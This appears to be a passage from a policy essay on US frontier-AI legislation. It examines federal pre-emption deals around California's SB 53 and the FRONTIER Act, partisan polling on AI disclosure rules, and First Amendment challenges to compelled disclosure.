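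In return, states would lose for three years the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though they could still regulate how people use or deploy AI. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the time limit would force Congress to return to the subject. It also said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and "preempt" two other California laws. But the draft itself did not distinguish between the two groups, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out, so the distinction was political rather than legal.

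AB 2013, one of the laws in the "preempt" group, requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The sponsors would have abolished this duty for start-ups and open-source developers, and concentrated disclosure on the frontier companies. A critic who liked the draft for that reason would be supporting less disclosure from some developers and more from others.

Pre-emption did not win over the technology industry. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quoted Patrick Hedger of the trade association NetChoice, who warned that the "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements" could put trade secrets at risk. His quoted objection doesn't mention published safety frameworks. This suggests NetChoice objected mainly to outsiders inspecting companies' private records, though one sentence to a newspaper is weak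 evidence of its whole position.

Other opponents disliked the pre-emption itself. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Chip Roy, a very conservative Republican from Texas, called federal pre-emption a "non-starter". On 16 June, 203 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, asked Congress to remove the pre-emption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers.

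### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors took comments for seven weeks and introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in late July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the same six sponsors and shows that the House sent the bill to its energy and science committees.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties:

| Tier | Test, in addition to training a frontier model | Main duties |
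|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a framework; annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

A well-funded start-up below SB 53's revenue threshold could therefore face heavier duties under the federal bill than in California.

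The FRONTIER Act goes beyond disclosure. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level outweighed by the model's expected benefits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's release, internal use or further development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and later ones up to 90 days each. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

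Much of this resembles SB 1047, which free-market groups had fought. Yet Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called the federal bill "light-touch" and said it got the balance right. In his statement, which Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office reproduced in *What They're Saying*, he praised the bill for overseeing a handful of companies and leaving everyone else alone. He also valued its "audit-and-disclosure infrastructure" for keeping Congress, the courts and the public informed.

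A free-market reader might also like the bill's limits on emergency powers. Emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to justify an order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and the developer could challenge a final order in court. The appeal of a written procedure became less abstract than it would have seemed in 2025 after the government used an export-control directive in June 2026 to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The bill might not have prevented that directive, since officials could have cited some other ground, such as foreign espionage.

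The sponsors also narrowed the pre-emption. Under section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state could "adopt or enforce" a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. California could argue that its existing duties are not "new", although Trahan's summary says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53.

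The clause also has an odd gap, because it overrides state disclosure laws but mentions no state conduct rules except requirements to get a certificate or other approval. Read literally, it would stop California from requiring a safety framework but not from passing something like SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, which is the opposite of what free-market critics would want. A court might still strike down such a duty for conflicting with the federal scheme.

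Several groups that had disliked the June draft were happier with this one. Capitol Releases recorded the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the earlier draft. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute welcomed the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. This is a serious concern because large developers would have a year after the bill became law to publish their frameworks. Trahan's explanation of the June draft mentioned an expiry date for the pre-emption, but her July summary does not. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the new rules.

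### The Senate, Cato and Anthropic

Senate negotiators wanted even more from AI developers in exchange for pre-emption. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report on talks between Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have.

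Cruz championed a 2025 moratorium that placed no obligations on developers. Fourteen months later he was negotiating over a duty of care, the central conduct rule of SB 1047. He may have become more worried about AI, or he may have learned that pre-emption can't pass without concessions. He said he was working on catastrophic risks from biological and nuclear threats, which fits the first explanation, but the 99–1 vote also gave him good reason to make concessions.

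Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed a separate framework for frontier AI. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute assessed it on 9 October in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026). Londono wrote that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, but that it "must be a unifying, preemptive statute" to do so. This suggests that Londono could accept a statute if it replaced state law.

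A week later Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to a report in The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic had supported SB 53 in 2025 without asking for pre-emption, so its draft shows that a company can back a state disclosure law and later try to replace it.

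Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December.

### Would SB 53 do as a national standard?

A simpler bargain would be to make SB 53 federal law without adding further requirements. Wiener's remark in February suggests that he could accept something close to this. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks it would be a bad deal, even though the group calls SB 53 a good first step for a state. It objects that SB 53 requires no audits, sets no minimum standards and gives the government no emergency powers, and that Congress would find the law hard to update. California passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, but changing a federal law can take years even when everyone agrees on the change.

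The difficulty of updating is the most important of these objections for the bargain. A reasonable state law can make a poor federal one, because a state that gets the thresholds wrong can correct them the next year, and other states can try something different in the meantime. Pre-emption stops other states from experimenting, and Congress acts so slowly that a correction is unlikely. The FRONTIER Act only partly solves this problem, because it lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

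Free-market critics could use the same facts to argue for the bargain. Ball, Chilson and Greenhut all feared that SB 53 would lead to stricter laws, and a federal disclosure rule that states can't add to and Congress rarely amends is about the best protection against that. The difficulty of strengthening the rule, which Americans for Responsible Innovation sees as the main defect of a federal SB 53, would be the main attraction for these critics.

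### What support for the bargain proves

Someone who supports disclosure together with pre-emption may value both, or may dislike disclosure and put up with it to get rid of state laws. Suppose two critics each value pre-emption at 10 points, but the first rates a federal disclosure rule at -3 and the second rates it at +3. The package is worth 7 points to the first critic and 13 to the second. Both would sign the same letter of support, and the first may sincerely call the package a good bill, although only the second accepts disclosure for its own sake.

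A critic's support for a strict federal package is somewhat better evidence that they accept disclosure rules than support for a lax one is. A critic who only wanted lighter regulation would have little reason to exchange SB 53 for the FRONTIER Act, which adds audits, minimum standards and larger fines. But pre-emption also blocks future state laws, and a critic who expects those to be much worse might accept even the FRONTIER Act to avoid them.

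A few statements would separate the two kinds of critic:

| Statement | What it would show |
|---|---|
| "I would support this disclosure rule even if states kept their own laws." | The critic accepts disclosure for its own sake |
| "If Congress is going to pre-empt the states anyway, I would rather it included the disclosure rule." | The same, and more cleanly, because state law is equally restricted in both cases |
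| "If the pre-emption expires, Congress should keep the disclosure rule." | The same |
| "I would accept pre-emption with no disclosure rule." | The critic wants pre-emption, but may or may not want disclosure |
| "I would prefer pre-emption with no disclosure rule." | The critic regards disclosure as a price |

Ball's record fits the first statement most closely. He thought SB 53 worth passing in September 2025, when no federal law restricted the states and the moratorium had just failed. The Reason Foundation's position roughly fits too, since it offered SB 53 as a possible model for other states until Congress acted. Hammond praised keeping Congress, the courts and the public informed, which is a reason to want disclosure whatever happens to state law. But he also praised the "coherent federal standard", and he didn't say whether he would support the bill without it.

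Thierer supported the five-year moratorium, so his openness to federal transparency rules is weak evidence that he wants them. Londono and Day made a national law their condition but didn't say whether they would prefer that it include disclosure. NetChoice complained about audits and data-sharing, which suggests that it sees them as concessions, but its view of published safety plans is unclear.

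The bargain can also make people who accept disclosure look like opponents of it. Roy and the 98 Republican state legislators objected to losing state power, and a conservative who shares that objection might vote against the FRONTIER Act while accepting safety frameworks and incident reports. Someone who dislikes the bill's disclosure rules might still vote for it to be rid of California's, and so appear to support disclosure.

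## Surveys and message experiments

Votes and political bargains depend on party loyalty, pre-emption and other issues as well as people's views on disclosure. A pollster can ask about disclosure separately, then ask the same people about testing, audits or a ban. If free-market supporters find disclosure easier to accept than other AI rules, support on the right should fall noticeably as the rules get stricter. In polls from 2025 and 2026, Republican support falls very little until the proposed rule is a ban.

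### Disclosure beside stricter rules

The polling company Verasight ran the closest test in June 2026, when it surveyed 1,690 American adults at its own expense. It asked whether the law should make AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their strongest systems. It also asked about independent review of those systems and about letting the government block a risky one. The table shows the results by party from Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) beside those of two other polls that covered several rules at once.

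| Poll | Rule | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | Publish safety test results | 90% | 88% |
| | Independent review | 91% | 87% |
| | Government power to block release | 83% | 80% |
| University of Maryland, July–August 2025 | Disclose training information to the government on request | 76% | 77% |
| | Government audits | 78% | 82% |
| | Government test before use | 81% | 84% |
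| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Whistleblower protection | 68% | 70% |
| | Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |
| | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, if the alternative is no regulation | 73% | 56% |

In Verasight's survey, the power to block, which was the stricter rule, had less support than disclosure. The difference was about the same in both parties, at eight points among Republicans and seven among Democrats.

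The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found the opposite order, with disclosure the least popular of the three rules among Republicans. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the answers of 1,202 respondents, who first read a briefing and arguments from both sides. But the questions concerned AI that makes decisions about matters such as hiring and health care, and companies would have disclosed information to officials rather than the public. A free-market supporter might well dislike disclosure to officials more than a published safety policy.

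The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its whistleblower question, printed in *AI Toplines* (2026), described Senator Grassley's federal bill and named its Republican and Democratic sponsors. The question included the supporters' case, followed by a warning that employees might "leak proprietary information under the guise of safety concerns". The two-point difference among Republicans between whistleblower protection and mandatory testing is too small to be meaningful, because the margin of error for Republicans alone is about seven points.

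The ban is the only rule in the table that clearly divided the parties. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AIPI's report on the poll, puts the widest partisan gap at 11 points, on export controls, but the gap on the ban question was 17. Nearly a quarter of Republicans preferred no regulation to a ban, compared with 11 per cent of Democrats.

Republican voters also seem comfortable with licensing, the rule that free-market critics like least. In an AIPI poll from early 2025, 74 per cent of respondents in each party chose mandatory safety measures and approval by a government board before release, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked 750 Republican voters similar questions in May 2026 for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Of these voters, 71 per cent wanted the law to require independent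 security testing and 85 per cent supported outside audits. Some of ARI's questions were leading. One asked respondents to choose between a quotation about letting "the private sector cook" and one about keeping things safe.

Pollsters have paid less attention to SB 53's other main duties, publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. According to GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026), three-quarters of Massachusetts voters in a July 2026 poll favoured creating a commission to help regulate AI companies. The bill containing the commission would also have required safety frameworks, but support for the commission doesn't imply equal support for that requirement.

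### How wording changed support for SB 1047

Polls on SB 1047 show how much answers can depend on the question. Most of the pollsters or their clients had a stake in the result. AIPI published its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) in July and a second poll in August. Two of the bill's co-sponsors also commissioned polls, and Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) describes one of these polls. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a Bold Decision poll, which Rosenblatt (2024) summarised in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*.

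| Date in 2024 | Whose poll | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor | 77% | – |
| July | AIPI | 59% | 20% |
| Early August | AIPI | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Promoted by the Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | 62% | 25% |
| September, national | Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor | 80% | – |

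Rosenblatt's question described SB 1047 as a bill that could make small start-ups pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they didn't implement orders from "state bureaucrats", and that might drive jobs out of California. It included no argument in favour. Respondents had already been told in an earlier question that AI could bring the state up to 11 million jobs. The line about small start-ups was misleading because the bill applied only above a high cost threshold. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill.

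AIPI's July question was fairer because it included opponents' worry about small and open-source developers. But it described the bill in terms of safety tests and "catastrophic harm" and didn't mention the new state board.

After critics objected to its earlier polls, AIPI wrote the September questions with Ball, then one of the bill's leading opponents. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the wording. The first question mentioned safety protocols, audits, the state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, then gave the arguments against the bill and the arguments for it, in that order. Of 1,018 likely California voters, 62 per cent supported the bill, including 68 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans. This is probably the most trustworthy poll on the bill. Support was 34 points higher than in the Chamber's poll a month earlier,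 more than twice the 15-point gap between the parties, which suggests that wording mattered more than party.

Support fell as respondents learned more. After reading longer arguments, 54 per cent sided with the supporters, and after reading who was on each side, 48 per cent did. Between those two questions, support among Democrats fell from 61 to 50 per cent, perhaps because the listed opponents included Nancy Pelosi and the listed supporters included Elon Musk. Support among Republicans barely changed, from 46 to 47 per cent.

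Answers about federal and state power depend just as much on the wording of the question. In June 2026 only 16 per cent of voters, and 20 per cent of Republicans, told AIPI that states should not be allowed to regulate AI. AIPI called pre-emption the weakest proposal it tested. But half the sample, including 47 per cent of Republicans, chose to let states regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation". That answer is compatible with pre-emption, as long as Congress replaces the state laws with federal ones. Voters rejected a bargain like the 2025 moratorium, but many might accept one like the FRONTIER Act.

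SB 53 attracted far less polling than SB 1047. The nearest equivalent is a survey in the district of Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who co-wrote the Great American AI Act. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that opposes his bill, reported that 56 per cent of the constituents it surveyed opposed his efforts to weaken California's laws on catastrophic risk. "Weaken" is not a neutral word, and many of his constituents are Democrats.

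### Republicans are a poor substitute for free-market critics

Almost all these polls sort people by party, and many Republican voters don't hold free-market views. Verasight also asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, and 59 per cent of Republicans supported it when the question didn't say whose idea it was. Few policies are further from economic liberty, so Republican support for safety rules is weak evidence of how a libertarian would respond.

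Ordinary polls contain too few libertarians to analyse separately. In AIPI's June 2026 sample, 823 people said how they had voted in the 2024 presidential election, and the Libertarian candidate's share rounded to zero.

In ARI's poll, 17 per cent of Republicans preferred voluntary testing to stricter rules, and 12 per cent wanted no testing standards. ARI didn't ask these 216 people whether they would accept a law that only made companies publish their test results, which is very close to the question at issue.

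### Randomised experiments

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to measuring free-market belief. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. To isolate the effect of each feature on people's choices, the researchers randomly varied whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed it, and whether it applied nationally or internationally.

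People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation. The effects of government authorship and international scope were about a quarter as large. Lundgren and Tallberg also scored respondents from left to right using questions about income equality, private ownership and the government's responsibilities. Ideology made no difference to any of the three preferences, although they had predicted that people on the left would be more in favour of government rules.

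This result suggests that free-market objections to AI rules are uncommon among the general public, even on the economic right. But it combines data from seven countries, including China, and someone who mildly favours private ownership can count as right-wing without being libertarian. The experiment also treated government rules and company rules as alternatives, so none of its proposals resembled SB 53, under which the state enforces standards that companies write.

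Verasight told a randomly chosen group of respondents to its stock-transfer question that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist. Republican support was 48 per cent in that group, 11 points lower than in the group that didn't see his name. Overall support was five points lower. Polls on AI rules rarely mention that a San Francisco Democrat wrote SB 53 or that Gavin Newsom signed it, so they may overstate how many Republicans would support the actual law.

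National security may appeal to Republicans as a reason for government oversight of AI, judging by answers to AIPI's questions. Republicans were nine points more likely than Democrats to support government testing for national security risks, but six points less likely to prefer government-led safety standards to company-led ones. AIPI didn't randomise which description respondents saw, and the questions differed in other ways. Republicans may also have supported the testing because the Trump administration would be doing it.

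No published experiment appears to test the anti-fraud or consumer-information argument on people with free-market views. Campaigns and companies often test messages privately, so unpublished results may exist.

### Why large majorities prove little

Survey respondents can support a rule without paying for the audit, waiting longer for a product or giving up another policy. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight's fuller account of its results, the four answers from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose" add up to 100 per cent, so people without an opinion apparently had to pick a side. In the same survey, 56 per cent said they didn't know enough about a prominent dispute between Anthropic and the government to say whom they trusted on safety, and many of them had presumably given little thought to test disclosure either.

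The Program for Public Consultation found that majorities of its respondents found arguments against regulating decision-making AI convincing, and larger majorities found arguments in favour convincing. People who find both sides convincing can easily change their answers when the wording changes. Broader questions also produce smaller majorities. In a Vanderbilt University poll, only 61 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats favoured regulating AI (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026).

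Mentioning a drawback doesn't always reduce support. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 79 per cent of Republicans and 88 per cent of Democrats favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But slower progress is a vague drawback that most people don't expect to affect them personally.

Easy agreement inflates support for every rule, but probably not equally. A ban or a licence costs far more than publishing a document, so leaving costs out of a question inflates support for the stricter rules more. If respondents had to weigh realistic costs, disclosure might do better by comparison than it does in these polls.

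Majority support among voters is an even weaker guide to the views of legislators and think tanks. In the poll that Ball helped write, 53 per cent of California's Republican voters supported SB 1047, but only 12 per cent of Republicans in the Assembly had voted for it two weeks earlier. Legislators hear from lobbyists and party leaders, and few expect to lose an election over frontier AI. Think-tank analysts do not answer to voters, and their employers hire them partly for their principles.

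Surveys of officials show a party divide that mostly doesn't appear in surveys of the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys in 2022 and 2023, found that Republican local policymakers were significantly less supportive than others of government AI regulation in general and of rules to ensure that AI systems are safe. Those surveys are old and didn't ask about disclosure separately, but they show that researchers can put such questions to officials.

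### A study that would settle it

A good study would identify free-market supporters by asking everyone about regulation, taxes and private property before mentioning AI. It would then randomly assign half the participants to read about a law like SB 53 and half to read about one like SB 1047, with realistic costs for each. Within each half, participants would be randomly assigned one of five versions: no argument, or an argument from fraud, consumer information, safety or national security. Everyone would also read the best objection to the law.

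If disclosure especially appeals to free-market supporters, the gap in support between the two laws should be larger among them than among everyone else. If the anti-fraud argument explains that appeal, it should raise their support for the SB 53-style law more than the other arguments do.

The study would need about 3,900 free-market supporters. With support near 50 per cent, having the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two arguments takes about 390 people per argument, and testing five versions for each of two laws makes ten groups. If one adult in ten qualified, the researchers would have to screen about 39,000 people. Detecting a five-point difference would take four times as many.

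To test whether participants would give up money to support their stated views, the researchers could give each one a few dollars to keep or donate to a group campaigning for or against the law. They could also run a smaller version with state legislators and their staff, asking whether they would support the disclosure law if states kept their own AI rules and, separately, whether they would support it if Congress overrode those rules.

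## The constitutional challenge to compelled disclosure

A critic can think a disclosure law is sensible, well drafted and inexpensive to comply with, and still believe it is unconstitutional. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it, and it protects companies as well as people. SB 53 compels speech because it requires developers to publish documents about how their products might cause a catastrophe.

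Since the late 1930s, American courts have let legislatures regulate business conduct for almost any plausible reason, but they examine rules about speech much more closely. A law that made AI developers test their models could therefore be easier to defend than one that made them publish their opinions of the results. There is also a political worry that a state could make a company discuss a danger in the state's own terms, then use the answers to embarrass it into changing its behaviour, without ever passing a rule about that behaviour. And a developer that thinks talk of AI catastrophe is overblown would still have to write a document organised around it. President Trump's December 2025 executive order gave the objection to compelled disclosure official backing by telling officials to look for state disclosure rules that might violate the First Amendment.

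### Three tests

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe the tests that courts apply to compelled speech.

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure reasonably relates to a substantial state interest and isn't unduly burdensome | The law survives |
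| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Hard to predict |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |

A judge has to decide whether a disclosure is commercial speech and, if so, whether it is factual and uncontroversial. Commercial speech includes advertising and other offers to sell something, but courts disagree about what else it covers.

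The lenient test comes from a 1985 case about a misleading advertisement. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that an advertiser has very little constitutional interest in withholding a fact about his service.

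The Court limited that leniency in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA) v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* didn't cover the notice because it described the state's services rather than the centres' own and because abortion is a controversial topic. The majority added that it was not questioning long-accepted safety warnings or factual disclosures about products.

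Judges have disagreed since then about what makes a fact controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket. Later panels of the court rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. The same reasoning could threaten any law about catastrophic AI risk, because experts disagree about that risk too.

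### Two California reporting laws

The Ninth Circuit blocked parts of two California reporting laws in 2024, and lawyers challenging SB 53 would probably start with those cases.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and report regularly to the attorney general on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar material. X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued. The trial judge upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but the appeals panel applied strict scrutiny to the reports. It reasoned that a company's view of what counts as hate speech is an opinion on a controversial political question, not part of an offer to sell anything. The panel thought the state had narrower options, such as requiring a company to disclose whether it moderated a category of speech without making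 it define the category. It also suggested that a state could require companies to publish content policies they already had.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the trade association NetChoice challenged a California law on online services that children were likely to use. The law required businesses to report on whether their products might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold recount that the court applied strict scrutiny because the law made businesses "opine on and mitigate" the risk. California pointed out that the reports were confidential, but the court answered that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government will read what a company has to write.

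### The climate ruling of November 2026

The most useful recent precedent for SB 53 is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided on 9 November 2026. The case concerned two California climate disclosure laws. SB 253 requires companies with revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions each year. SB 261 requires companies with revenue above $500 million, the same threshold as in SB 53, to publish a report every two years on the financial risks climate change poses to them. The panel considered only whether the business groups' First Amendment claims were likely to succeed, so the ruling isn't final.

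| Required disclosure | Test applied | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from the company's own operations and the energy it buys | Intermediate scrutiny | Constitutional |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |
| Climate-related financial risks | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |

The Ninth Circuit panel treated a company's own emissions as facts that matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the panel comparing these disclosures to "product warnings in capital markets". The panel also credited studies in which compulsory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent. Evidence that disclosure works can therefore help a law survive, but California has no such evidence for AI.

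The risk-report requirement failed because it called for predictions and value judgments. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should influence their strategy. The court thought California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure instead, or regulated emissions directly if it wanted to lower them.

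Direct regulation is an awkward alternative to disclosure for free-market critics. A court could strike down part of SB 53 on First Amendment grounds because California could have regulated dangerous models directly. The state might then have a better legal case for something like SB 1047 than for a disclosure law.

The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) records that the US Chamber of Commerce called the decision a victory. The attorney general's office defended both laws. Either side could ask the Supreme Court or a larger Ninth Circuit panel to review the decision.

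### xAI and the training-data law

The first big First Amendment test of an AI disclosure law concerns AB 2013, California's training-data law. It requires summaries of training data, including the data's sources and approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued in the federal court for the Central District of California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that AB 2013 compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague.

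Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He held that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they would help people compare AI models on the market. xAI had argued that the law's real aim was to remove bias from training data, which would have suggested that it targeted particular viewpoints. But Bernal found that the language about bias came from a supporter's testimony, and that the law did not require any disclosures about bias.

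Even so, he did not apply *Zauderer*. He was inclined to regard the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court had used that lenient test only against misleading advertising. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead and concluded it was too early to tell whether the law demanded more than necessary. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later.

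xAI appealed, and on 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* A broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explained. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten them less. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California in the case, put xAI's chance of winning at "probably pretty low".

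The climate decision makes that estimate more plausible, because a summary of training data describes what the developer itself has done, much like a report of its own emissions. But if California won on those grounds, the ruling would not protect the parts of SB 53 that involve predictions.

### What the two framings are worth in court

The anti-fraud argument is legally strongest when a law punishes deception, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. It could also help justify compelled disclosure. Some judges and business groups want to limit *Zauderer*'s lenient test to laws that prevent deception, and a disclosure law with that purpose would qualify even on their reading.

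But the state needs evidence that companies deceive people. In the climate case, California argued that some companies misled consumers by advertising their environmental commitments. The Ninth Circuit said the record did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled anyone. SB 53 has a similar weakness, because the legislature complained of incomplete information rather than lies. It found that developers' reporting was not always consistent and sufficient.

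The consumer-information argument helps to show that a disclosure is commercial speech, and so helps the law avoid strict scrutiny. Judge Bernal accepted a version of this argument. It is harder to make for SB 53, because catastrophic risk falls mainly on people who never bought the product. The legislature's findings mention protecting consumers, but put more emphasis on informing "the government and the public".

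California has a better defense of compelled disclosure if it argues that investors need the information. A catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 defines could ruin the developer responsible, so its shareholders have good reason to want to know about its precautions. The law firm Akerman compared Illinois's similar law, SB 315, to federal securities law, because neither requires the government to decide which products are good. California doesn't have to limit such a law to publicly traded companies, because the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument for that limit in the climate case.

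Reason and some other free-market supporters of disclosure favored it mainly because it gives policymakers evidence. That argument is less useful in court because informing legislators, though a legitimate purpose, does little to connect a document to a sale or an investment.

### SB 53's duties under these tests

The ban on false statements is the SB 53 duty most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge when it is applied to what developers tell customers and investors. The First Amendment doesn't protect a developer that falsely tells a hospital it ran the BioCheck test. But the ban covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, in any setting. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so false statements outside commerce can have constitutional protection. A chief executive who writes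 in a newspaper that fears of AI takeover are nonsense is mostly expressing an opinion, and a court would probably read the ban narrowly enough to exclude the article. SB 53's exception for good-faith statements also limits the ban's reach.

**Transparency reports.** The basic contents of a transparency report, such as the release date, are ordinary product facts, and a challenge to disclosing them would almost certainly fail. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which can mix facts with predictions. For example, "Novices using the model completed 14 of BioCheck's 40 steps" reports the result of a test the developer ran, while "Releasing the model won't materially increase the chance of a pandemic" is a prediction and looks more like the climate-risk reports.

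California could answer that SB 53 only makes a developer summarise assessments it has carried out under its own framework, so the developer isn't adopting the conclusions of the state or anyone else. This answer is good but incomplete, because the state also requires large developers to have a framework and to address catastrophic risk in it.

*X Corp.* offers some support for California's framework requirement, because the panel was willing to let states require companies to publish existing policies. Most leading developers had safety policies before SB 53. But a developer without one has to write it and cover ten subjects the legislature chose. A challenger would compare this to the climate-risk reports, in which companies had to discuss a contested subject under headings set by the state.

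The best reply to the constitutional challenge is that SB 53 mostly requires a developer to describe what it does, whatever it believes about the danger. A developer could write that it considers the risk tiny and then explain its tests. The requirement most vulnerable to challenge is the account of how the developer decides which capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk", since this is hard to write without making predictions. The duty to comply with the framework regulates conduct, so it raises fewer speech problems, but there would be little left to enforce if a court struck down the duty to write a framework.

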